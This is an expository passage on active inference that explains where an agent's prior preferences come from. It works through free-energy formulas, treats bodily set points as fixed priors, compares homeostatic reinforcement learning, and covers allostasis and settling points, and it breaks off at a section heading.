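# Where prior preferences come from in active inference: bodily set points, evolution and learning

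## What a prior preference is and why its origin needs explaining

Active inference is a theory that treats perception, learning and action as probabilistic inference. It grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, and researchers use it to simulate behaviour, model neurological symptoms and control robots. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world and acts to bring about the outcomes it expects, so its goals are included in its expectations. For an agent whose goal is to stay warm, the modeller writes down a probability distribution in which warmth is very likely and cold very unlikely. The agent then acts to make its outcomes match this distribution, which is called its prior preference.

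In most published models, the agent has its prior preference from the start. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared several ways of specifying it and found that earlier work had given the matter "hardly any attention". The mathematics defines precisely what a preference does once an agent has one, but barely covers how the agent acquired it. Explaining why that is a problem requires some of this mathematics.

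### Generative models, surprise and free energy

A generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and body produce its observations. Each observation that the agent receives, from outside or inside the body, is an outcome. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, give the example of a heat source: the warmth on the skin is the outcome, and the temperature of the source is the hidden state that the agent has to infer. With $o$ for the outcome and $s$ for the state, the model is

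$$P(o,s) = P(o|s)\,P(s)$$

The factor $P(o|s)$, the likelihood, gives the probability of each outcome in each state. The factor $P(s)$ is the agent's belief about the state before it observes any outcome.

Suppose a woman wakes in a dark cabin and does not know whether the stove is still burning. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. If it is burning she has a 90 per cent chance of feeling warm, and if it has gone out a 10 per cent chance. Her overall probability of feeling warm is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.34. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model,

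$$\text{surprise} = -\ln P(o)$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Warmth would carry a surprise of 1.08 nats and cold one of 0.42. The term is purely technical, and an agent can register a high surprise without feeling surprised.

Computing $P(o)$ means adding up over every state that could have produced the outcome. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, point out that this sum soon becomes unmanageable as states multiply. The agent therefore minimises a more tractable quantity, the variational free energy:

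$$F = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)] - \ln P(o)$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the agent's working belief about the state, and $P(s|o)$ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give it after the outcome. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two match and never negative, so $F$ can never drop below the surprise. If the woman feels warm but keeps her 30 per cent belief that the stove is burning, $F$ is 1.64 nats. Bayes' rule raises that belief to 79 per cent, and $F$ falls to the surprise, 1.08 nats. After that, only a different outcome would lower $F$ further.

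Under her model, a cold cabin is the less surprising outcome. If she acted to minimise surprise relative to what she believes about the cabin, she would let the stove go out. Active inference avoids this result by scoring future outcomes against a second distribution, which describes what the agent acts to bring about.

### How a preference enters a plan

The literature calls a plan a policy: a sequence of actions, written $\pi$. For each plan the agent works out its predicted outcomes, $Q(o|\pi)$, the distribution of outcomes that it expects to follow. It compares these with the prior preference $P(o|C)$, a distribution in which "probable" plays the part of "wanted". The letter $C$ stands for the numbers that define the preference. The score by which the agent compares plans is the expected free energy:

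$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln P(o|C)]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the predicted outcomes, and a lower $G$ means a better plan. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign in front of the expected log preference turns it into a penalty, which is close to zero for outcomes that the agent strongly prefers and large for those with a tiny preferred probability. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) equates this part of the score with what psychologists call reward and economists call utility. Epistemic value is the information about hidden states that the agent expects to gain from a plan. It is never negative, and subtracting it reduces the penalty.

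*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) isolates epistemic value in a small example. An agent is unsure of its position, with a variance of 2, and its sensor becomes noisier as it moves away from the origin. If the agent stays put, the noise variance is 1 and the next reading has an epistemic value of 0.55 nats. If it moves two units away, the noise variance rises to 5 and the value falls to 0.17 nats. Active inference usually describes such differences in terms of precision, the inverse variance of a belief, which sets how strongly a deviation from that belief counts. Here the sensor's precision drops from 1 to 0.2. If the noise were the same everywhere, both moves would have the same epistemic value, and the agent's preferences alone would decide between them.

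The same score has another form, which shows more plainly what a preference does:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P(o|C)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Expected free energy can be written as risk plus ambiguity, or as the expected surprisal of outcomes under the agent's preferences minus epistemic value. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) derives one form from the other. Risk equals that surprisal minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and ambiguity equals the same entropy minus epistemic value, so the entropy cancels when risk and ambiguity are added.

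Risk is smallest when the predicted distribution of outcomes matches the preferred one, so minimising risk can differ from getting the favourite outcome as often as possible. For example, an agent might prefer warmth with a probability of 0.9 and cold with 0.1, in a world where each state produces exactly one outcome. A plan that delivers warmth nine times in ten has a risk of zero, while a plan that always delivers it has a risk of about 0.11 nats and scores worse. Sajid and colleagues contrast this with reward maximisation, though they add that some algorithms in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a numerical reward signal, also aim to match a target distribution.

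### Writing a preference down

Modellers seldom choose the probabilities directly. They assign each outcome a utility $U(o)$ and convert the utilities with the softmax function:

$$P(o|C) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}}$$

Adding the same constant to every utility multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same and only differences between utilities matter.

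Sajid and colleagues tested their agents on a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a Frisbee to fetch and a hole to avoid. They gave the Frisbee a log preference of +4 nats and the hole one of −4. A true log probability cannot be positive, so only the difference between the two values is meaningful. That difference of 8 nats makes the Frisbee $e^8$, or about 2,981, times as probable as the hole under the agent's preferences. If these were the only two outcomes, their preferred probabilities would be 0.9997 and 0.0003. Utilities of +8 and 0 would give the same agent. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) sets preferences in the same way for a structure that has to deform as much as possible. Each step up in sensor amplitude adds one nat, so each level is about 2.7 times as probable as the one below.

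Before she has felt anything, the woman in the cabin has a utility of +4 for warmth and −4 for cold. She can relight the stove, which makes it certain to burn, or lie still. Relighting brings warmth 90 per cent of the time, so her preferences contribute 0.80 nats to its expected free energy, $G$. It yields no information, because she already knows what state the stove will be in. Lying still brings warmth 34 per cent of the time, so her preferences contribute 5.28 nats. Subtracting 0.32 for the information she will gain about the stove from what she feels leaves 4.96. Another softmax, over $-G$, turns these scores into choice probabilities and gives relighting about 98 per cent.

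With equal utilities for warmth and cold, both plans score the same on preference and differ only by the 0.32 nats of information. Lying still, which would tell her whether the stove has died, then becomes more likely than lighting it, at 58 per cent. A gap of a little under 0.6 nats between her utilities is enough to make lighting the stove the likelier choice, so even a weak preference can determine what an agent does.

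Besides setting all utilities equal, a modeller can leave out a preference over a variable by treating the agent as preferring whatever it predicts. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) does this, so the agent's risk for that variable is zero under every plan, and only ambiguity remains.

Some models place preferences over hidden states and others over outcomes. A preference over states always implies one over outcomes, but Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that a preference over outcomes may not correspond to any preference over states. For example, if a sensor identifies each of two states correctly only 60 per cent of the time, no preference over those states can give one reading a preferred probability of 80 per cent.

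### Three distributions that share the word "prior"

The example now has three probabilities for warmth. The woman's beliefs about how the world is give it 0.34, her prediction for the plan of relighting the stove gives it 0.9, and her preference gives it 0.9997. The first should change when she learns more about the cabin, and the second when she considers a different plan. The account so far doesn't specify when, or whether, the third should change.

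Writers on active inference have often blurred preferences and predictions. Champion and colleagues complain that parts of the literature write both the preference and the model's overall probability of an outcome as $P(o)$, and that some earlier papers treat the two as the same thing. They argue that the preference is not part of the generative model, and they use a forecast distribution for what the agent predicts and a separate target distribution for what it is meant to reach. Others keep the preference inside the model and accept that the model is then biased. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, use the image of a "crooked scientist" who looks for evidence for a hypothesis he has already decided to confirm.

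The distinction between expecting an outcome and preferring it matters for explaining where preferences come from. An agent should base its beliefs about the world on experience, so if it often finds the cabin cold, it should come to expect cold. It does not follow that it should also come to want cold, but using one symbol for both makes it easy to infer the preference from the expectation.

### Where the numbers could come from

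The equations work with any preference, and an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which one it has. Sajid and colleagues ran 100 agents for 100 episodes on the frozen lake and varied only the preferences. Agents that liked the Frisbee and disliked the hole scored 99.5 out of 100 and needed about three moves. Agents with no preferences scored 44. Agents that disliked the hole but were indifferent to the Frisbee scored zero. The hole could be in either of two squares, with the Frisbee in the other, so these agents avoided both and wandered until time ran out.

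In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment or from whoever built it. Active inference moves the reward into the agent, so an outcome's value depends on the agent that observes it. Sajid and colleagues count this as an advance because it removes a circle in which rewards are whatever reinforces behaviour and behaviour is whatever secures rewards. But a similar circle can reappear. Da Costa and colleagues define a preference as "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". If the only evidence for a preference is that the agent works towards something, the preference doesn't explain why it does. For the preference to explain the behaviour, something other than that behaviour has to determine the distribution of preferred outcomes.

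An account from physics lets an observer infer preferences from a system that already persists. Such a system tends to return to a characteristic spread of states after a disturbance, and Da Costa and colleagues identify that spread with the agent's preferences. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) applies the term "prior preferences" to a probability density over the paths that things outside the system take, and claims only that such systems will look as if they minimise risk. This account does not explain how a camel and a polar bear came to have different preferences, or how to choose the numbers to put into a new robot.

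The candidate sources work at very different speeds. Natural selection acts over generations on the phenotype, an organism's observable characteristics, which in this literature include the range of states the organism typically occupies. If preferences come from selection, an individual inherits them already formed, and any change happens across generations.

Other preferences may be part of how the body regulates itself. An interoceptive outcome is a signal about the body's own state, such as temperature or blood glucose. A set point is the value that regulation keeps a bodily variable near, and active inference treats it as the mean of a prior belief about that variable. The regulated variables stay much the same throughout life, but their set points can change, because allostasis, which is regulation that acts before a bodily need arises, works partly by changing them.

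Experience can alter preferences within a single lifetime. In reward-free preference learning, the agent updates its prior preferences from its own history, with no reward signal. A common method uses Dirichlet counts, which tally how often each outcome has occurred and serve as a learnable prior over a probability distribution. The preferences can then change while the updating rule stays fixed.

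An artificial agent's preferences can also come from somebody else, who types in numbers, borrows a reward function or demonstrates the task. This can happen before the agent first acts or at any time afterwards, and the preference distribution then stays fixed unless the designer adds a learning rule. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, how to define an artificial agent's preferences is still unresolved for many practical applications.

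Over minutes, a pressing need may change how much each preference counts without changing the set of possible outcomes. A change in perception is easy to mistake for a change in preference. A thirsty animal might seek water because water now matters more to it, or because it senses its dehydration more sharply. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares these mechanisms in simulated agents. Reweighting preferences changed which outcomes an agent sought, while raising sensory precision changed the evidence it received and how it used that evidence. On the original layouts, reweighting helped where the unmodified agent struggled to survive but reduced survival where that agent already coped, apparently because it committed agents too heavily to one need. Both mechanisms also changed where the agents went and therefore what they later learned, so an observer who sees only a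 shift in behaviour cannot safely conclude that preferences have changed.

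## Bodily set points as prior beliefs

Physiologists have long described the body as keeping certain variables near set points, which look like ready-made preferences. The core temperature of the woman in the cabin stays near 37 °C whether or not the stove is burning, even though nobody has assigned a utility to that temperature. If active inference can treat set points as prior beliefs, then some of an agent's preferences come from its body, and a modeller can measure them instead of assuming them.

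Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, put this idea into equations as part of a theory of fatigue and depression. In their account, the mean of each belief is a set point, and the variance reflects the range of values compatible with life. Circuits in the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord encode these beliefs and drive the reflexes that fulfil them. Earlier writers had connected bodily regulation with active inference but had not given a concrete mathematical mechanism. Stephan and colleagues offered a deliberately simple one.

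### The reflex step by step

Suppose that the belief about core temperature is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the sensor is accurate enough for $x$ to stand for both the temperature and the reading. The surprise of a reading is then

$$-\ln p(x) = \frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2} + \ln\!\big(s\sqrt{2\pi}\big)$$

The second term is the same for every reading, so the first term alone gives the surprise added by being away from the set point. With a set point of 37 °C and a reading of 38 °C, the deviation adds 1/(2 × 0.25), or 2 nats, if $s$ is 0.5, and 1/(2 × 4), or 0.125 nats, if $s$ is 2. The same deviation therefore adds sixteen times as much surprise under the narrower belief. The added surprise also grows with the square of the distance from the set point, so a reading of 39 °C would add 8 nats under the narrow belief and 0.5 under the wide one.

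The reflex starts from the sensory signal. A circuit compares the reading with the one it would receive at the set point, and the difference, here one degree, is the prediction error. The circuit then multiplies this error by the precision of the belief, $1/s^2$, which is 4 for the narrow belief and 0.25 for the wide one. The result, with its sign reversed, sets the strength of the corrective action, such as sweating:

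$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{x-m}{s^2}$$

The constant $\lambda$ measures how slowly the body responds, so it is small for the reflex that steadies blood pressure and large for regulation by hormones. As the temperature falls toward 37 °C, the error shrinks and the action drops to zero. The reflex is faster under the narrow belief, where the error halves in about 0.17 $\lambda$, than under the wide one, where it takes 2.8 $\lambda$.

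Stephan and colleagues obtained this rule by reversing the standard formula for updating a belief. In perception, a precision-weighted error moves the belief towards the reading. If the belief and the sensor both have a precision of 4, a reading of 38 °C moves a belief of 37 °C to 37.5 °C, and further readings of 38 °C would move it closer to 38 °C. A reflex that relied on such a belief would soon stop resisting the heat. Stephan and colleagues therefore fix the belief's mean and precision so that no reading can revise them, and the error changes the body instead.

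The belief becomes a preference when it is held fixed. When the woman overheats, "my temperature is 37 °C" is false, and the reflex works only because nothing corrects that belief. She still needs an accurate estimate of her actual temperature to plan anything, so her brain has to represent how warm she is separately from how warm she should be. The equations do not explain why the belief is fixed at a particular value. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) suggest that evolution shaped these values for an initial set of priors.

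When a belief is fixed and action fails, the error persists, and so does the surprise. Stephan and colleagues define "dyshomeostasis" as this chronic surprise about the body, and propose that the brain monitors how well it has regulated the body. Persistent failure would first produce fatigue, which may be useful because it makes a person rest, and later a general belief that nothing she does will help, which they identify with depression. They offered this as a hypothesis to test with brain imaging, and the reflex equations do not depend on it.

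### Vital and flexible variables

The prior's standard deviation is meant to represent how much a variable can safely vary. Stephan and colleagues give blood oxygen a very narrow prior and blood pressure a wider one. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, similarly suggests that the body keeps blood acidity and core temperature within narrow limits but lets heart rate and blood pressure change, for example when an animal flees a predator.

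Because the formula divides each deviation by its own standard deviation, it puts variables with different units on a common scale. A deviation of one standard deviation always adds half a nat of surprisal, whether the variable is measured in degrees or millimetres of mercury. If an agent is one standard deviation too cold and two standard deviations short of glucose, the cold adds 0.5 nats and the lack of glucose adds 2, so the agent would gain more by eating than by warming up.

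This convenience comes from the normal distribution, which may be the wrong shape. It is symmetrical, whereas low blood glucose becomes dangerous sooner than high blood glucose. Its penalty for straying from the set point also rises smoothly, but some variables may do little harm over a wide range and then suddenly become fatal. A modeller can choose a skewed or flat-topped distribution instead, but then has more parameters to justify. Stephan and colleagues used the normal distribution for a fictitious variable and did not fit it to measurements from a body.

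### Drive and reward in homeostatic reinforcement learning

Two years earlier, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had reached a similar view starting from reinforcement learning and classical models of homeostasis. Reinforcement learning describes how an animal learns to obtain rewards but takes the rewards as given. Classical models of homeostasis describe corrective responses, such as eating when glucose is low, but not how an animal learns to find food. Keramati and Gutkin joined the two by defining reward as movement towards a set point.

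They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. The animal's drive is a measure of its distance from the set points:

$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current value of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ are constants that determine how drive grows with distance from the set point. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

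With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal that is 10 units short of food and has no other need has a drive of 100. A 3-unit meal reduces the deficit to 7 and the drive to 49, so its reward is 51. The same meal has a reward of only 15 when the animal is 4 units short, and −3 when the animal is 1 unit short, because it overshoots the set point. A hungry animal should also prefer a reliable meal to a gamble. At a deficit of 10, an even chance of 6 units or nothing has an average reward of 42, compared with 51 for a certain 3 units.

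Needs also interact. An animal 4 units short of food and 10 units short of water has a drive of about 101.3, and the meal lowers it only to 100.0, so thirst cuts the reward for eating from 15 to about 1.3. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with this pattern, in which a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Their formula produces all these effects below the set point as long as $n > m > 1$.

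Keramati and Gutkin argue that their drive is the same as surprise. If an organism's long-run probability of being in a bodily state is proportional to $e^{-D}$, then drive equals the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant. In the example with a single need, drive is the square of the deficit, which exactly matches the set-point model's cost under a normal distribution with a variance of one half.

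The models can differ when an animal has two needs. If each variable has its own separate normal prior, the surprises add, so a meal removes the same amount of surprise whether or not the animal is thirsty. The animal may still drink first because drinking removes more surprise, but thirst does not make food less valuable. To reproduce the suppression of one appetite by another, active inference needs a joint belief about several variables rather than a separate set point and variance for each.

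The two theories also apply penalties at different times, because reward measures improvement while active inference scores the states themselves. One plan might take drive from 4 down to 0 and back to 4, and another from 4 up to 16 and back. The rewards are +4 and −4 for the first plan and −12 and +12 for the second, so both add up to zero, although only the second puts the animal in danger. Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising reward and minimising deviation lead to the same behaviour only if the animal discounts the future. If each reward is weighted at 90 per cent of the one before it, the plans score 0.4 and −1.2. An active inference agent that adds up the penalty for each state it passes through gets 4 for the first plan and 20 for the second, so it can tell them apart without discounting.

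Reward learning and prior preferences also differ in how they treat states that an agent has never been in. A reward learner that starts with no knowledge has to move away from the set point to learn that doing so is bad. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 such agents for 1,500 steps, starting each one 30 units from the set point. The agents drifted back before going very far, and none got more than 61 units away. A lethal limit at 100 units would have killed none of them, but a limit at 50 would have killed at least one. A prior preference specifies how undesirable unvisited states are from the start, although the agent may still have to learn which actions lead to them.

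### Whether the prior only renames the set point

*The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (Morville, Friston and colleagues, 2018) argues that the two older approaches to bodily regulation, control theory and reinforcement learning, rest on circular definitions or unprincipled drive functions, or else ignore how changeable the environment is. It argues that active inference can avoid these faults.

Sajid and colleagues also call reward circular. This criticism applies more to ordinary reinforcement learning than to the account of Keramati and Gutkin, who make the same criticism. They avoid the circularity by defining reward in terms of the body's state, which a physiologist can measure without observing the animal's choices.

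The drive function is more open to criticism, because a critic can fairly say that Keramati and Gutkin chose it to produce the behaviour it is meant to explain. The theory does not fix $n$, $m$ or the set points, which they call free parameters of an evolutionary process. To explain why animals overeat sweet and fatty food, they also add a term to the reward that is unrelated to need.

But active inference leaves modellers the same freedom. They can turn any drive function into a prior by taking $e^{-D}$ and rescaling it, if the total is finite, and can recover a drive from any prior by taking the negative logarithm. A modeller who has no reason to choose $n = 4$ therefore has no better reason to choose the corresponding distribution. Morville and colleagues are right that the prior has a clearer meaning than the drive, but that meaning does not determine the parameter values.

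The translation does add a common scale for comfort and information. In the cabin, the woman could gain 0.32 nats of information about the stove. Removing a one-degree deviation from her set point is worth more than that if the standard deviation $s$ is 0.5 and less if it is 2, so $s$ determines whether she should warm herself or investigate. A drive function has no natural unit, and a reinforcement learner would need an extra parameter to weigh comfort against information. In active inference, $s$ already sets that weighting. But if the modeller adjusts $s$ until the simulated behaviour looks right, it is just as much a free parameter.

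A prior over bodily states could be defined by the states in which healthy members of a species are usually found. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, treat surprise as relative to this phenotype, so dry land is highly surprising for a fish but not for a land animal. A physiologist could then record an animal's temperature for a month and calculate the mean and variance.

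A recording of body temperature reflects the animal's surroundings as well as its preference. If random disturbances continually act on the reflex described by Stephan and colleagues, the temperature will wander around 37 °C. Disturbances of a certain strength would give it a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the same as the prior's. If they were half as strong, the standard deviation of the recording would fall to 0.25 °C, although the prior had not changed. A physiologist who inferred the preference from the recording would then conclude that the precision was 16 instead of 4, and would mistake calmer surroundings for a stronger preference.

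Measuring what the body can survive would avoid this problem. Keramati and Gutkin give 45 °C as a body temperature from which an organism cannot return, and researchers can establish such a limit without observing an animal's choices. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, mention survival constraints, alongside active inference, as a possible way around the difficulties of homeostatic reinforcement learning. Upper and lower limits bound the range but don't determine where in it the set point lies or how steeply the penalty for deviating from it should rise. Treating a set point as a prior therefore gives a precise account of how a bodily value guides action, but mostly leaves the origin of that value to be explained by physiology or evolutionary history.

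### Moving a set point before the need arises

Bodies often act before anything has gone wrong. Krupnik (2024), in *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, gives the example of blood pressure rising before a person stands up. Stephan and colleagues explain such allostasis as a change in the prior itself. Higher levels of the brain predict what is coming and alter the mean or precision of the belief that the reflex acts to fulfil. The reflex then regulates around the new value without any separate command. For example, a temporary change in the belief about how concentrated the blood should be can make an animal drink before it is seriously dehydrated.

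They simulated both kinds of change with a variable that starts with a set point of 1 and a precision of 1. The first disturbance, of 1.5 units, is unexpected, and the reflex slowly corrects it. Before the second disturbance, whose direction is predictable, the set point rises to 2. The variable rises to match, so the disturbance lowers it to about 0.5 instead of −0.5, and it stays well away from a critical threshold. The set point then returns to 1.

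The direction of the third disturbance is uncertain beforehand, and moving the mean could make things worse, so the precision rises from 1 to 4 instead. A deviation of 1.5 units now contributes 4.5 nats to surprisal, up from 1.125, and the corrective action starts out four times as strong. The faster recovery would protect the agent if another disturbance followed soon. But the stronger reflex also amplifies sensor noise, which makes the simulated variable visibly less steady before the disturbance arrives.

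The simulation shows what moving a set point can do, but not how a brain would know when to move one, because Stephan and colleagues did not model the higher levels and entered the forecasts by hand. They name the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate and the subgenual cortex as regions with the right connections for adjusting set points. In their account, set points form a hierarchy, so the body may temporarily give up normal blood pressure for something more important, such as avoiding injury in a fight.

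Levels of this hierarchy can conflict. Krupnik describes a man running for a bus. The plan to catch it predicts that he will use a lot of energy, and his heart rate and blood flow rise to meet the prediction. As he runs, his muscles drift from their set points and the accumulating errors produce fatigue, which favours slowing down. Whether he keeps running depends on how much weight each prediction carries.

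In *simulating interoceptive inference*, Anil Seth announced simulations by Alec Tschantz, Giovanni Pezzulo, himself and others. The simulations treat homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control as separate forms of regulation, all of which reduce the discrepancy between the bodily sensations an agent expects and those it gets. For body temperature, homeostatic control might mean sweating once the body is hot, allostatic control sweating before exercise has warmed it, and goal-directed control walking into the shade. The distinction matters here because only some forms of anticipation require a set point to move.

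An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss shows how hard it can be to tell. Each day, experimenters gave animals the same cue and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

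Stephan and colleagues' account would fit this result if the cue temporarily raised the set point. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the result with simulated agents whose set point never moved. Those agents learned that warming up after the cue reduced the total deviation from the set point over the following hours. An active inference agent with a fixed prior could reach the same conclusion if it planned far enough ahead. Keramati and Gutkin also argue that animals should be able to learn arbitrary anticipatory actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas they read the theory of allostasis as allowing only reflexes. An active inference agent that can plan would press the lever too, so that prediction does not distinguish between the explanations either.

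A better test would be whether the animal defends the new value. In a fever, people shiver at 37 °C and stop once they are hotter, as one would expect if their set point had risen. If the ethanol cue also raises the set point, animals that have heard it should resist mild cooling back to their normal temperature, even when they have another way to prevent the later drop. If the set point has not changed, they should prefer that other way, because it spares them from overheating. The temperatures recorded in the experiment fit both accounts, so we cannot tell from them whether the animals' preferences changed or only their plans.

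### Competing needs in one agent

A similar ambiguity arises when several needs are urgent at once. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* compares sharper bodily signals with reweighted preferences in simulated agents that must manage hunger, thirst and oxygen. The agents live on a grid of 36 squares, one with food and one with water. Their internal food and water levels drop by one at every step. Drinking restores a third of the thirst range, but the water submerges the agent, and its oxygen falls by two levels per step until it returns to land. An agent dies if any of the three reaches its limit.

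In the unmodified agent, each bodily signal is correct with probability 0.65. The paper calls this probability "precision", though it is not an inverse variance. The first intervention raises it to 0.9 for whichever need seems closest to its limit and lowers it to 0.525 for the other two, so the sum of the three probabilities stays the same. The second intervention does not change the signals, but raises the agent's preference for food or water as its estimate of hunger or thirst grows. In the main experiment, agents attempted 20 episodes of 120 steps on each of 11 layouts, with eight random seeds per layout.

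| Agent | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.56 |
| Reweighted preferences | 0.67 |
| More reliable signal for the most urgent need | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

More reliable signals produced a clear gain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.44. There was no clear gain from reweighting preferences alone, as the interval of −0.06 to 0.27 includes zero. Poor estimates of need do not explain this result, because giving the agents their true bodily levels left survival under reweighting unchanged on every layout.

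The apparent split between struggling and coping agents could explain the uncertain result. Reweighting had raised survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the unmodified agent did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. But the researchers had found the split only after seeing the results, so they fixed their analysis in advance and tested for the split on 72 new layouts.

The pattern did not recur. Reweighting had no detectable effect on the 24 hardest layouts (−0.008) and helped most on the 24 easiest (0.19). Over all 72 layouts, both interventions helped on average, reweighting by 0.08, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. The ranking by difficulty was crude, because in the trial runs the unmodified agent survived equally long on 51 of the layouts. It lasted 8.3 per cent of an episode, or about ten steps, which is how long an untended hunger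 or thirst level takes to fall from ten to zero. Some of these layouts may have been too hard for any change of preference to help. Even so, the only evidence that reweighting rescues struggling agents and harms those that cope comes from 11 layouts and a split chosen after the results were known.

On the original layouts, better signals made the agents more certain about their bodies, while reweighting kept the most endangered need further from its limit. Reweighting also narrowed the range of bodily states the agents experienced, so they learned less about the states they rarely visited and slightly more about the others.

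The study is a less direct test of set points because its reweighting changes how strongly the agent prefers food and water on the grid and includes no preference over levels of hunger or thirst. Oxygen, which recovers by itself on land, gets no reweighted preference, while the other intervention can improve the oxygen signal. This asymmetry may explain part of the difference in survival. An experiment closer to the proposal of Stephan and colleagues would shift the mean or precision of a belief about each bodily level and compare the results.

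### Body weight and settling points

All of this assumes that the body defends a particular value. But some variables, especially body weight, may stay steady because they reach a settling point, a level at which opposing processes happen to balance without anything in the body representing it as a target.

Suppose, to simplify, that a man burns 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram he weighs and habitually eats 2,400. At 80 kilograms he burns exactly what he eats. At 90 he burns 2,700 and loses weight, and at 70 he burns 2,100 and gains it. If a holiday or an illness changes his weight, it returns to 80 as if his body were defending it, although no circuit compares his weight with 80.

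Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Such a system can be given an energy function whose minimum is at the settling point, and this function serves as their drive. For the man, it would be proportional to the squared difference between his weight and 80 kilograms. The same translation as before turns it into a normal prior with a mean of 80 kilograms.

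The translation works, but the resulting prior depends on the man's circumstances. If his habitual meals grow to 2,550 kilocalories, he settles at 85 kilograms, and the mean of his supposed prior moves to 85 too. If the preference for 80 kilograms belonged to the man himself, he would eat less at other times or burn more as his weight rose above 80, until it came back down. Set points and settling points both produce recovery from a brief disturbance, so that recovery cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished by looking for compensation after a lasting change in food or activity.

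How much the difference matters depends on whether active inference is a useful way of describing adaptive behaviour or a claim about what organisms compute. Corcoran and colleagues note that this question is still open for the free energy principle. If active inference is only a description, a settling point counts as a prior preference just as a set point does, and the preference does not explain why the weight is stable. Stephan and colleagues make the stronger claim, since their reflex requires neurons that hold a value and compare signals with it. Extending that claim to body weight requires physiological evidence, which the equations cannot provide.

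Even when there is a set point, inferring the preferred weight from a stable weight can give the wrong answer. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that started 50 units below their set point ate ordinary food until they reached it and stayed there. Other agents had food with the same energy content but an added reward for its taste, and they levelled off above the set point, even though the set point was the same.

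A body might also resist only large departures. Its prior would then be nearly flat across a wide range and steep at the edges. For example, a penalty of $(d/10)^8$ nats, where $d$ is the distance in kilograms from the middle of the range, is 0.004 nats at 5 kilograms, 1 nat at 10 and about 26 at 15. A normal prior with the same penalty at 10 kilograms would have a penalty of 0.25 nats at 5 and only 2.25 at 15. Under the flat prior, a person's weight could drift by several kilograms with her diet and meet almost no resistance, but larger changes would meet a great deal. The distribution would still have a mean, but she would hardly prefer it to the weights on either side, and her food supply would determine where in the range she ended up.

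## From bodily needs to goals in the outside world

When the woman in the cabin runs low on glucose, her liver can release some from its stores, but eventually she has to find food. Her set point for blood glucose, which is a prior belief, contains no information about bread, shops or a neighbour who might share a meal. If a few fixed preferences over interoceptive outcomes are to explain what people and animals pursue, something has to connect those preferences to objects, places and other people.

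The connection is hard to learn because bread raises her glucose minutes or hours after she eats it, and by then she has done many other things. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier action produced a later result. Anatomy is a second obstacle, because the pathways for signals from inside the body do not connect directly with those for signals from the muscles at the lower levels of the brain. A glucose error can set off a reflex in a gland or the gut, but it cannot move an arm by itself.

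One solution is a generative model that covers signals from both the body and the outside world. A single hidden state, such as a burger within reach, predicts a certain sight and taste, a grasping movement, and more glucose later on. The animal cannot correct its glucose level immediately, but it can start eating, which serves as a proxy for the bodily change that will follow.

### Four levels of control

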